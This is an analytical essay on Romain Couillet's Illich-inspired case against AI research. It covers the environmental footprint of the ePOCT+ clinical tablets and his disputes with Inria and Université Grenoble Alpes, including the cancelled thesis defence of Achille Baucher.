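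D'Acremont shares some of his worries about tablets. In the same slides she called for a fair-trade-style "FAIRTABLETTE" and urged colleagues not to store useless data. Her team also estimated the footprint of the ePOCT+ project in *Resources consumption and environmental impacts of the DYNAMIC digital health intervention* (Karlen, Emery and colleagues, 2026). They found that a year of the project in 40 facilities, which treated about 91,000 children, emitted an estimated 20.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Digital equipment and its electricity accounted for 5 tonnes, or about 55 grams per child, while the reduction in medicines saved 14.5 tonnes. The tablets therefore look defensible in terms of carbon emissions. But Karlen and colleagues also warned that rapid digitalisation could make health systems more dependent on fossil fuels and raw materials, which is close to Couillet's objection.

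### High-tech means for a low-tech tool

Researchers needed electricity to make the paper tree, though using it takes none. To learn which signs predicted which disease, they first had to diagnose each child with blood cultures, genetic tests for viruses and chest X-rays. The machine learning was a small part of the work, and an ordinary computer could do it. The example therefore supports Couillet's view that useful AI doesn't need ever-larger networks, but a society without modern laboratories couldn't have produced the tree.

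Such a society would also struggle to keep the paper tree up to date. For example, health workers in much of Africa used to treat fever as malaria, a rule that became less reliable as malaria declined. Couillet and his colleagues wanted tools that could eventually work without computers and that communities could renew on their own. The paper tree meets only the first aim.

They saw the danger in using high-tech means to make low-tech tools. They wrote that the climate emergency means no one can rule out this approach, but that it needs another red line. That line is hard to draw and serves as an "alibi" for green growth, the idea that economies can keep expanding while their environmental damage falls. A laboratory could justify almost any computing by promising that it will one day produce a simple tool. They offered no rule to prevent this. One possible rule would ask researchers to name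 the tool in advance and count all the resources needed to make it.

### Medical benefits and a vague test

The Tanzanian trials also make the medical objection to Couillet more concrete. He and his co-authors accepted that research had let many people survive diseases that were once incurable, but they replied that past a certain point a tool does society more harm than good. Illich gave the example of advanced surgery, which uses money to treat a minority when basic hygiene and care would often do more at lower cost.

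That is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that medical AI has passed the point of harm. D'Acremont estimated that ePOCT could prevent a million treatment failures a year if Tanzania used it nationwide. Yet ePOCT would fail a strict reading of Illich's test, because staff come to depend on tablets and electricity. But its benefits don't justify deep learning, since ePOCT runs on rules that people wrote and can read.

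Couillet's conditions set no limit on how much dependence is acceptable and give no way to weigh it against lives. A bicycle also depends on steel, rubber and factories. In the talk, he listed modern science, the Western health system and the Western school system as failures alongside the car. Few people would close hospitals on that basis, so failing the test can't be enough to condemn AI research either. That judgment depends on how badly a tool fails and what could replace it.

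Couillet seems to have recognised this. His slides score deep-learning, tablet and paper solutions from 0 to 100 on criteria that include repairability, performance, access and the user's independence, but they give no method for the scores. The 2021 paper leaves the choice of a "bonne métrique" (good metric) open. Other computer scientists have tried to make the idea more precise. In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, Quinton and Stefani use Illich to criticise digital technology and also argue for designing convivial digital systems. They keep the test but reject the conclusion that computer scientists should simply stop.

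### What researchers owe

Couillet's argument about researchers begins with Illich's view of expertise. As he and his co-authors described it in 2021, research takes over practical knowledge that people once shared, divides it into specialities and leaves it under the radical monopoly of a small elite. Sometimes the law enforces this, as when it bars self-taught people from practising medicine. Their own example was diet. They thought that teaching people to avoid foods that raise blood sugar quickly would prevent many diseases cheaply. But experts first had to discover which foods cause which diseases, so the example favours sharing results more widely over ending research.

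They then turned to the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck, who resigned from his research institute near Paris in 1970 because it took military money, and co-founded the ecological journal *Survivre*. In January 1972, he addressed hundreds of physicists and technicians at CERN, the European nuclear research centre, in the lecture *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* ("Shall we continue scientific research?"). He said he had been asking scientists why they did research, and that most found the question so strange that they wouldn't consider it. He had also raised it at a debate in Paris in December 1970, and the Grothendieck Institute published a transcript of that debate under the same title as the lecture.

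Grothendieck later taught at the University of Montpellier and wrote substantial mathematics in the 1980s, although according to the 2021 paper he gave up all scientific research. His course was closer to Couillet's than the paper suggests, because Couillet also kept a university post. Grothendieck's decision gives other researchers a reason to ask whether they should continue their work, and perhaps it gives some of them the courage to stop, but a famous mathematician's choice is not evidence that research does harm.

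Couillet and colleagues also reported cognitive dissonance among AI researchers, but they cited no survey, and uneasy researchers were probably more likely than contented ones to confide in Couillet. Even if the unease is common, it doesn't show that the researchers' doubts are correct.

### Whether one withdrawal matters

One objection to Couillet's stopping is that another mathematician can take his place and companies will train their models anyway. The objection is stronger because commercial AI developers can do without most of his former field, random matrix theory, which explains how some algorithms behave. Grothendieck's example isn't encouraging, since his question met silence, denial, evasion and opposition, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre, an activist group from Grenoble that opposes much modern technology.

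One reply is that a person can have a duty not to take part in something harmful even if it goes ahead without them, but this depends on AI research being wrong. The other is that a professor who leaves a field can affect more than his own output, through students, courses and public argument, though nobody has measured Couillet's influence.

Couillet blames his colleagues more than this reasoning allows. In *GPT dans l'amphi*, a 2025 column, he accuses computer science teachers of condemning lazy students because the teachers lack the courage to fight AI at its source, which for many of them is their own research. In the 2026 column on his empty class, he writes that "we", computer scientists, designed the "poison". Yet in *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* he says that French researchers have no idea what is inside ChatGPT. If so, they bear little direct responsibility for building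 it. They do share responsibility for their own projects, such as the €8.3 million SPRING programme, which developed humanoid robots for elderly patients. He quotes the programme's own report that participants were seriously concerned about dehumanised care.

### From simple methods to closed factories

In 2021 Couillet and colleagues made a moderate proposal in a paper that ends with the words "Pourquoi pas?" (why not?). They wanted to keep light, already trained networks and have new work use decision trees and methods close to linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of measurements to data. Such methods need little data, run on ordinary laptops and have a well-understood theory. People would use them to find patterns, learn from the results and eventually manage without the computer.

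By 20 June 2026, Couillet had moved from asking questions to calling for people to close semiconductor factories and data centres. He made the call in *Lisez la thèse !*, written in support of the doctoral student whose thesis defence the university had refused. He named Congolese miners, workers at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and children addicted to screens among the victims, and described opposing this "folie civilisationnelle" (civilisational madness) as a moral and vital duty.

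Some of this was present from the start, including the goal of doing without computers. In his talk, he already counted harm to miners against the tablets, and the 2021 rule against damaging other communities covers that harm. Someone who accepted the moving red line and expected energy supplies to collapse soon could reach the 2026 position without changing principles.

Other parts need premises that aren't in the 2021 paper. Children's dependence on screens fits Illich's test, but it mostly concerns phones and their apps, which a government could restrict without closing every chip factory. In 2021, war came up only in passing, among Grothendieck's reasons. In the late-2025 column, Couillet gave the example of a materials student who hoped for an ecological topic and ended up with defence funding for stealth drones. To justify a general closure from that case, he would have to argue that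 civilian and military research can't be separated.

He now accuses the "méthode scientifique" of annihilating humanity and life on Earth. That is harder to reconcile with his 2021 argument, which relied on climate science and measurements of computing. He could consistently reject scientific institutions while trusting their measurements, but he doesn't draw that distinction in the June text.

The demand for closures also conflicts with the transition he once proposed, because simple methods on ordinary laptops still depend on a supply of laptops. Karlen and colleagues assumed that the tablets in the Tanzanian clinics would last three years, and that laptops, routers and local servers would last five. If the world's chip factories closed, repairs might keep the devices running longer, but the clinics would have only a few years to move everything they needed to paper.

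## How colleagues and his university responded

### Colleagues who shared the criticism

Three Grenoble researchers co-signed Couillet's early critical papers: the CNRS signal processing researcher Pierre-Olivier Amblard, the computer scientist Denis Trystram and the philosopher Thierry Ménissier. All three apparently stayed in their fields. Amblard kept publishing mathematics, including a 2023 paper on Gaussian process regression, a standard machine learning method for fitting curves to data.

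Trystram worked on measuring AI's footprint. He co-supervised Mathilde Jay's thesis on the electricity use and environmental footprint of training machine learning models, on hardware ranging from supercomputers to small devices. She was due to defend it in October 2024, according to her page, *PhD Defense* (2024). Better measurements would have helped the 2021 paper, which took its main example from a single American training run. But engineers could also use them to make training more efficient, an approach Couillet had already dismissed.

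Ménissier ran MIAI's ethics chair from 2019 to 2024, so when he co-signed the 2022 articles, he held a post at an institute devoted to the research they criticised. He later co-supervised Eugène Favier's philosophy thesis on digital platforms, written for a joint doctorate between Grenoble and the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). ULB's *Soutenance publique de thèse* (2026) lists the defence for 24 January 2026 in Grenoble.

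Other computer scientists in the city share part of Couillet's position. Florence Maraninchi argues for "active resistance" to generative AI in universities, which is close to what Couillet asks of teachers in his columns. But Couillet wants society to give up digital technology as a whole, while a university could follow Maraninchi's advice and still teach and study the rest of computer science.

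Sophie Quinton, a researcher at Inria, France's national computing institute, draws on the philosopher Illich, as Couillet does, but is slower to give a verdict. In a March talk, *La science non faite de l’informatique dans l’Anthropocène*, Quinton (2026) went through five of Illich's threats to conviviality: environmental damage, radical monopoly, overprogramming (people need ever more instruction to get by), polarisation and obsolescence. On one slide, Quinton asked whether a technology that makes remote work easier is good or bad. It lets people live further from their jobs, for example, and it disrupts teams.

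Couillet notes in *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA* that two of Inria's 23 Grenoble teams work explicitly on criticism of digital technology, and that one has "décroissance" (degrowth) in its name. He calls these teams a green alibi that is unlikely to change national strategy. His own conflicts began when he criticised the projects of people who worked near him.

### The column and the team

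The account of the first three disputes comes from Couillet alone, in *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire*. He was a party to all of them, and Inria and the university may describe them differently.

The trouble started with Couillet's column on Inria. He wrote it after finding a comic-strip brochure beside the laboratory's coffee machine about the winners of an "innovative ideas" contest run by the institute's technology transfer office. One team had proposed a mobile app that models the user's home and gives advice on saving energy, such as closing the shutters when the sun is on the windows. Couillet considered this childish greenwashing and argued that Inria had become a factory for start-ups.

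He supported the argument with figures for 74 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 31 had closed or gone into receivership, 16 were not economically viable, 16 did not publish their accounts and 11 were viable. Couillet put the failure rate at 85%, but that counts every company with unpublished accounts as a failure. The true rate could be between 64% and 85%. He gave no rate for comparable companies elsewhere, so readers can't tell whether Inria's did unusually badly.

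According to Couillet, Inria's management then had him excluded from his Inria-linked research team after a tense meeting with the team's leader. He remained in the laboratory without a team. He says that nobody disputed what he had written and that the complaints were about his manner. If so, Inria punished him for his tone, which is a poor reason to remove a professor from a team. But team members also have to be willing to work together, and he had ridiculed colleagues' work in a local newspaper. Without Inria's version, it is impossible to say which of these led to his exclusion.

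### The internship

A few weeks later Couillet advertised an internship for master's students in computer science. In its title he promised "des actes, pas des mots !" (deeds, not words) and practical means of opposing the "technomonde", his term for a world organised around technology. Students would study concrete ways to bring about digital de-escalation and connect the history of resistance to technology with current events. His examples of these events were the burning of 5G masts, cyberattacks and local campaigns against the microelectronics industry.

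Seven students applied. Before Couillet had finished sorting the applications, the management of the computer science faculty called him in and told him many colleagues were worried. The managers said the topic was not computer science and matched nothing in the faculty's courses. Couillet answered that he already taught it in his 36-hour course on de-escalation, and that the students liked it. By his account, the director replied that popularity proved nothing and that the faculty owed its students a computer science education that the institution recognised.

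Both had a point. It's hard to say that the subject matched no teaching when a course was already on the timetable, but student approval doesn't settle what belongs to a discipline. The history of resistance to machines is an ordinary topic for a historian or sociologist, and security researchers routinely study cyberattacks. The title was a separate problem because it advertised means of opposition, and two of the three examples were crimes. A faculty could reasonably have asked for a clear line between studying sabotage and preparing it. Couillet doesn't report that anyone raised this or offered to let him rewrite the advertisement.

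### The conference of 22 January 2026

The third dispute was over a conference that Couillet and others had spent several weeks organising, on the links between Grenoble's computing laboratories and war. When he arrived at work at 7 a.m. on 22 January, less than three hours before the conference was due to start, the laboratory's director was waiting on the stairs with a written order from the university's president banning it.

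The order, parts of which Couillet quotes, described some guests as activist groups "dénués de lien avec une quelconque démarche scientifique" (with no link to any scientific approach). It also invoked the president's powers to keep order and called the conference likely to disturb it. The order named Couillet three times, and he stayed away. The other organisers decided to hold the conference outdoors, but it was raining, and security staff invited them in. About thirty people took part.

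A university can decline to host a meeting that it thinks has no academic value, but poor academic credentials don't make a meeting dangerous. French courts have applied a strict test to bans on grounds of public order since 1933, when the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled a mayor's ban on a literary lecture because the risk of unrest was not serious enough and the police could have dealt with it. The passages Couillet quotes from the order describe no specific threat, and his account of the day includes no disorder. The full order may have given more detail, and the president had to decide beforehand, but on the available evidence the ban looks excessive.

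Couillet also reports that a member of the laboratory's management told him everyone would have applauded a conference on war and "dual technologies" (those with civilian and military uses). This again suggests an objection to his manner more than to his subject. A softer title might have saved the event, though it would not have resolved the objection to the guests in the order.

Most colleagues seem to have neither joined nor opposed him. Couillet says that he and others had put up a dozen posters in the building for an earlier afternoon discussion about the harm screens do to children, and that one of the 600 researchers who work there came.

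### The Baucher case

The largest conflict concerned Achille Baucher, who had written a computer science thesis on digital de-escalation under Couillet's supervision. He was due to defend it on 1 June 2026, but the university cancelled the defence at the last minute. The regional daily Le Dauphiné Libéré and the environmental news site Reporterre covered the dispute.

Couillet sets out the main claims of Baucher's thesis in *Lisez la thèse !*. Baucher argues that digital technology speeds up the destruction of the world and that nobody can change course while continuing to develop it. In one chapter, he criticises the online courses in research ethics that doctoral students must take. For another chapter, he went from office to office in the IMAG building, which houses Grenoble's computing research, and asked people what they did there. He concluded that they mostly published for the sake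 of publishing. He ends the thesis by calling for the building to close.

This account of the university's reasons relies on Couillet's hostile summary. In *Science sans Bon Sens n’est que mort assurée*, he attributes the ban to the computer science doctoral school, which oversees doctoral training in the subject, and says the school judged that the thesis did not meet scientific norms. He also repeats the argument that the school has to make sure a computer science thesis is about computer science. He does not quote the decision, so it is unclear how much weight the university gave each reason.

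Couillet says the jury, the manuscript's reviewers, and those who had followed Baucher's progress each year were unanimous in their support. He adds that many scientists and defenders of academic freedom also supported Baucher.

Baucher then held an unofficial defence, which Couillet calls a "soutenance sauvage", before about 150 people. At the end he chanted "fermez l'IMAG !" (close IMAG) to loud applause. The event could not earn him a doctorate.

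Couillet also writes that the university's president, angered by the press coverage, raised the possibility of foreign interference in the case. Couillet doesn't quote or date the remark. He mocks the idea, joking that he and Baucher can only be Chinese agents, so it is unclear whether the president named a country. Nothing in his account supports the suspicion. Disputes over local laboratories explain the affair well enough, and Couillet had been in conflict with the university for months.

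A doctoral student can challenge a refusal in an administrative court, which would examine whether the university followed its procedures and gave lawful reasons. Neither of Couillet's essays mentions a complaint or a new date for the defence. When he wrote on 20 June, the dispute had lasted for weeks and the thesis was still undefended.

Université Grenoble Alpes' *Production scientifique* (2026), a press release of 12 June, reports a ceremony for 637 new doctors and does not mention Baucher. It also announces a prize for theses that contribute to ecological transformation, with the aim of a society that respects planetary limits. The university evidently accepts ecology as a subject for a doctorate, but the prize is little evidence of how it would treat a thesis calling for one of its own buildings to be closed.

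### Who may refuse a defence

French rules give the jury no vote on whether a defence takes place, even when its support is unanimous. Under a ministerial order of 2016, the supervisor proposes the defence and at least two reviewers report on the manuscript. The head of the university then decides on the basis of those reports, after hearing from the director of the doctoral school. The jury judges the work at the defence.

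Université Grenoble Alpes' *Defending your thesis*, a page from its doctoral school for the humanities, describes the same sequence, in which the president grants permission on the school's advice and in view of two favourable reports. Favourable reports are therefore a condition for permission, but the school also gives advice, which would have little purpose if it could never be negative. The university was probably entitled to look beyond the reports. It is harder to judge whether it had good enough reasons to overrule them.

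The jury's independence also has limits. According to the same page, the supervisor chooses the jury and the reviewers, and the president approves the jury's composition. If the computer science school works this way, Couillet chose the people whose unanimity he cites, and may have chosen sympathetic ones. National rules restrict that choice. At least half of a jury must come from outside the university, and according to a guide to the rules (Université de Poitiers, 2026), they also call for competence in the research field and require at least half the members to be professors or of equivalent rank. A supervisor can still choose sympathetic judges under these rules but can't easily fill a jury with people who lack expertise.

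The timing of its objections is the weakest part of the university's case. A committee meets each doctoral student every year and reports to the doctoral school, to catch problems early. If those reports were favourable, as Couillet says, the school had several chances to object to the subject. It might not have known how Baucher would write the final text, which could explain a late objection to method, but a late objection that the topic was not computer science is much harder to excuse.

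### Criticism of the thesis and its supervisor

The critics Couillet quotes say that the manuscript has no references and that they would not have authorised the defence. They also blame him as supervisor. He cites a blog post titled "pourquoi Romain Couillet n'est plus un collègue ?" ("why is Romain Couillet no longer a colleague?"), which he says came from scientists who favour degrowth, but he does not give its argument. If his description is right, some of his critics share much of his view of the economy and still reject what he did, which makes it difficult to dismiss them all as defenders of the digital industry.

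Couillet concedes that the thesis contains nothing new and no innovative result, and writes that Baucher openly admits this. This gives the university a stronger argument than any complaint about tone, because the 2016 order requires juries to assess whether the work is original and whether the candidate can place it in its scientific context. A jury might still find originality in the form or in the visits to colleagues' offices, and it should normally be the one to decide.

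It also supports the criticism of Couillet. He has published for two decades and knows what examiners expect. He had a professorship, but by proposing the thesis for defence in this form, he let a student with no permanent post carry most of the risk of a protest. But Baucher was an adult who may have wanted this confrontation, and Couillet's essays don't record what advice he gave. If he warned Baucher clearly and Baucher chose to go ahead, the criticism is much weaker.

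### His reply on method

Couillet's reply in *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée* opens with a joke that his own text "ne vaut rien" (is worth nothing) because it has no citations, axioms, theorems or proofs. He then argues that Baucher's text is full of references that anyone who has read critics of technology such as Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Günther Anders will recognize. He says Baucher doesn't name them because he put style before pedantry.

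References let a reader check a claim and see which ideas are the author's. If a thesis draws on almost a century of criticism without citing it, only readers who already know the books can tell Baucher's ideas from Anders's. The missing references matter even more because Couillet says that nothing in the thesis is new.

He contrasts the cold method of axiom, proof and theorem with Aristotle's rhetoric, which persuades through reason, emotion and the speaker's character. The first describes mathematics, his former field, better than it describes science in general. Historians and sociologists don't prove theorems, but they still say where their evidence comes from. Baucher's visits to offices could have been a respectable field study if he had explained whom he met, how he recorded their answers and what might count against his conclusion.

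Couillet's better argument is that researchers don't change course when they read how many grams of CO2 an email emits, because the damage is too large for people to feel. On this view, the mockery in the thesis was meant to move its readers. It did draw a crowd, with 150 people at the unofficial defence compared with one colleague at the discussion about children and screens. But Couillet complains that the uproar kept people from discussing the content of the thesis, and the tone probably contributed to that.

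His attack on the scientific method is much weaker. He cites the philosopher Simone Weil and presents Hitler's propaganda as a model of scientific method, to show that method without a moral purpose can serve any end. That conclusion is true, but Hitler moved crowds by emotion, so the example is a better argument against rhetoric than against science. Couillet also holds science responsible for nuclear weapons, petrochemicals and AI. Scientists did make these possible, but his case also relies on their climate measurements.

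Some of his opponents warn that without science only arbitrary, authoritarian power remains. Couillet answers that authoritarian leaders accept science and suppress only the fields that produce inconvenient truths, and that money from states and companies already makes research arbitrary. He is right about the funding, but if leaders suppress inconvenient findings, that is a reason to protect the methods that produced them.

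He proposes replacing the method with "Bon Sens" (good sense), which he derives loosely from Spinoza's ideas of reason and the drive to live. His model is the work of activists who investigate technology companies, criticise one another and sometimes, he says, produce more reliable information than scientists or the press. That may well be true in particular cases, but finding out would mean comparing the activists' claims with documents and measurements, which is most of what people mean by scientific method. Good sense alone cannot settle Couillet's disagreement with the faculty director who told him that digital technology would last another 500 or 1,000 years, because each presumably thought good sense was on his side.

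One complaint in Couillet's essay still stands despite these objections. He says that doctoral schools send politically committed researchers from one school to another because their work fits none of the listed themes. Favier's thesis on platforms fit in philosophy and Jay's measurements fit in computer science, but a thesis on whether a computing laboratory should exist, written by someone who works there, doesn't fit easily in either department. A university that wants such work done to a proper standard could appoint supervisors from both disciplines at the start and agree on the method before the student spends years writing.
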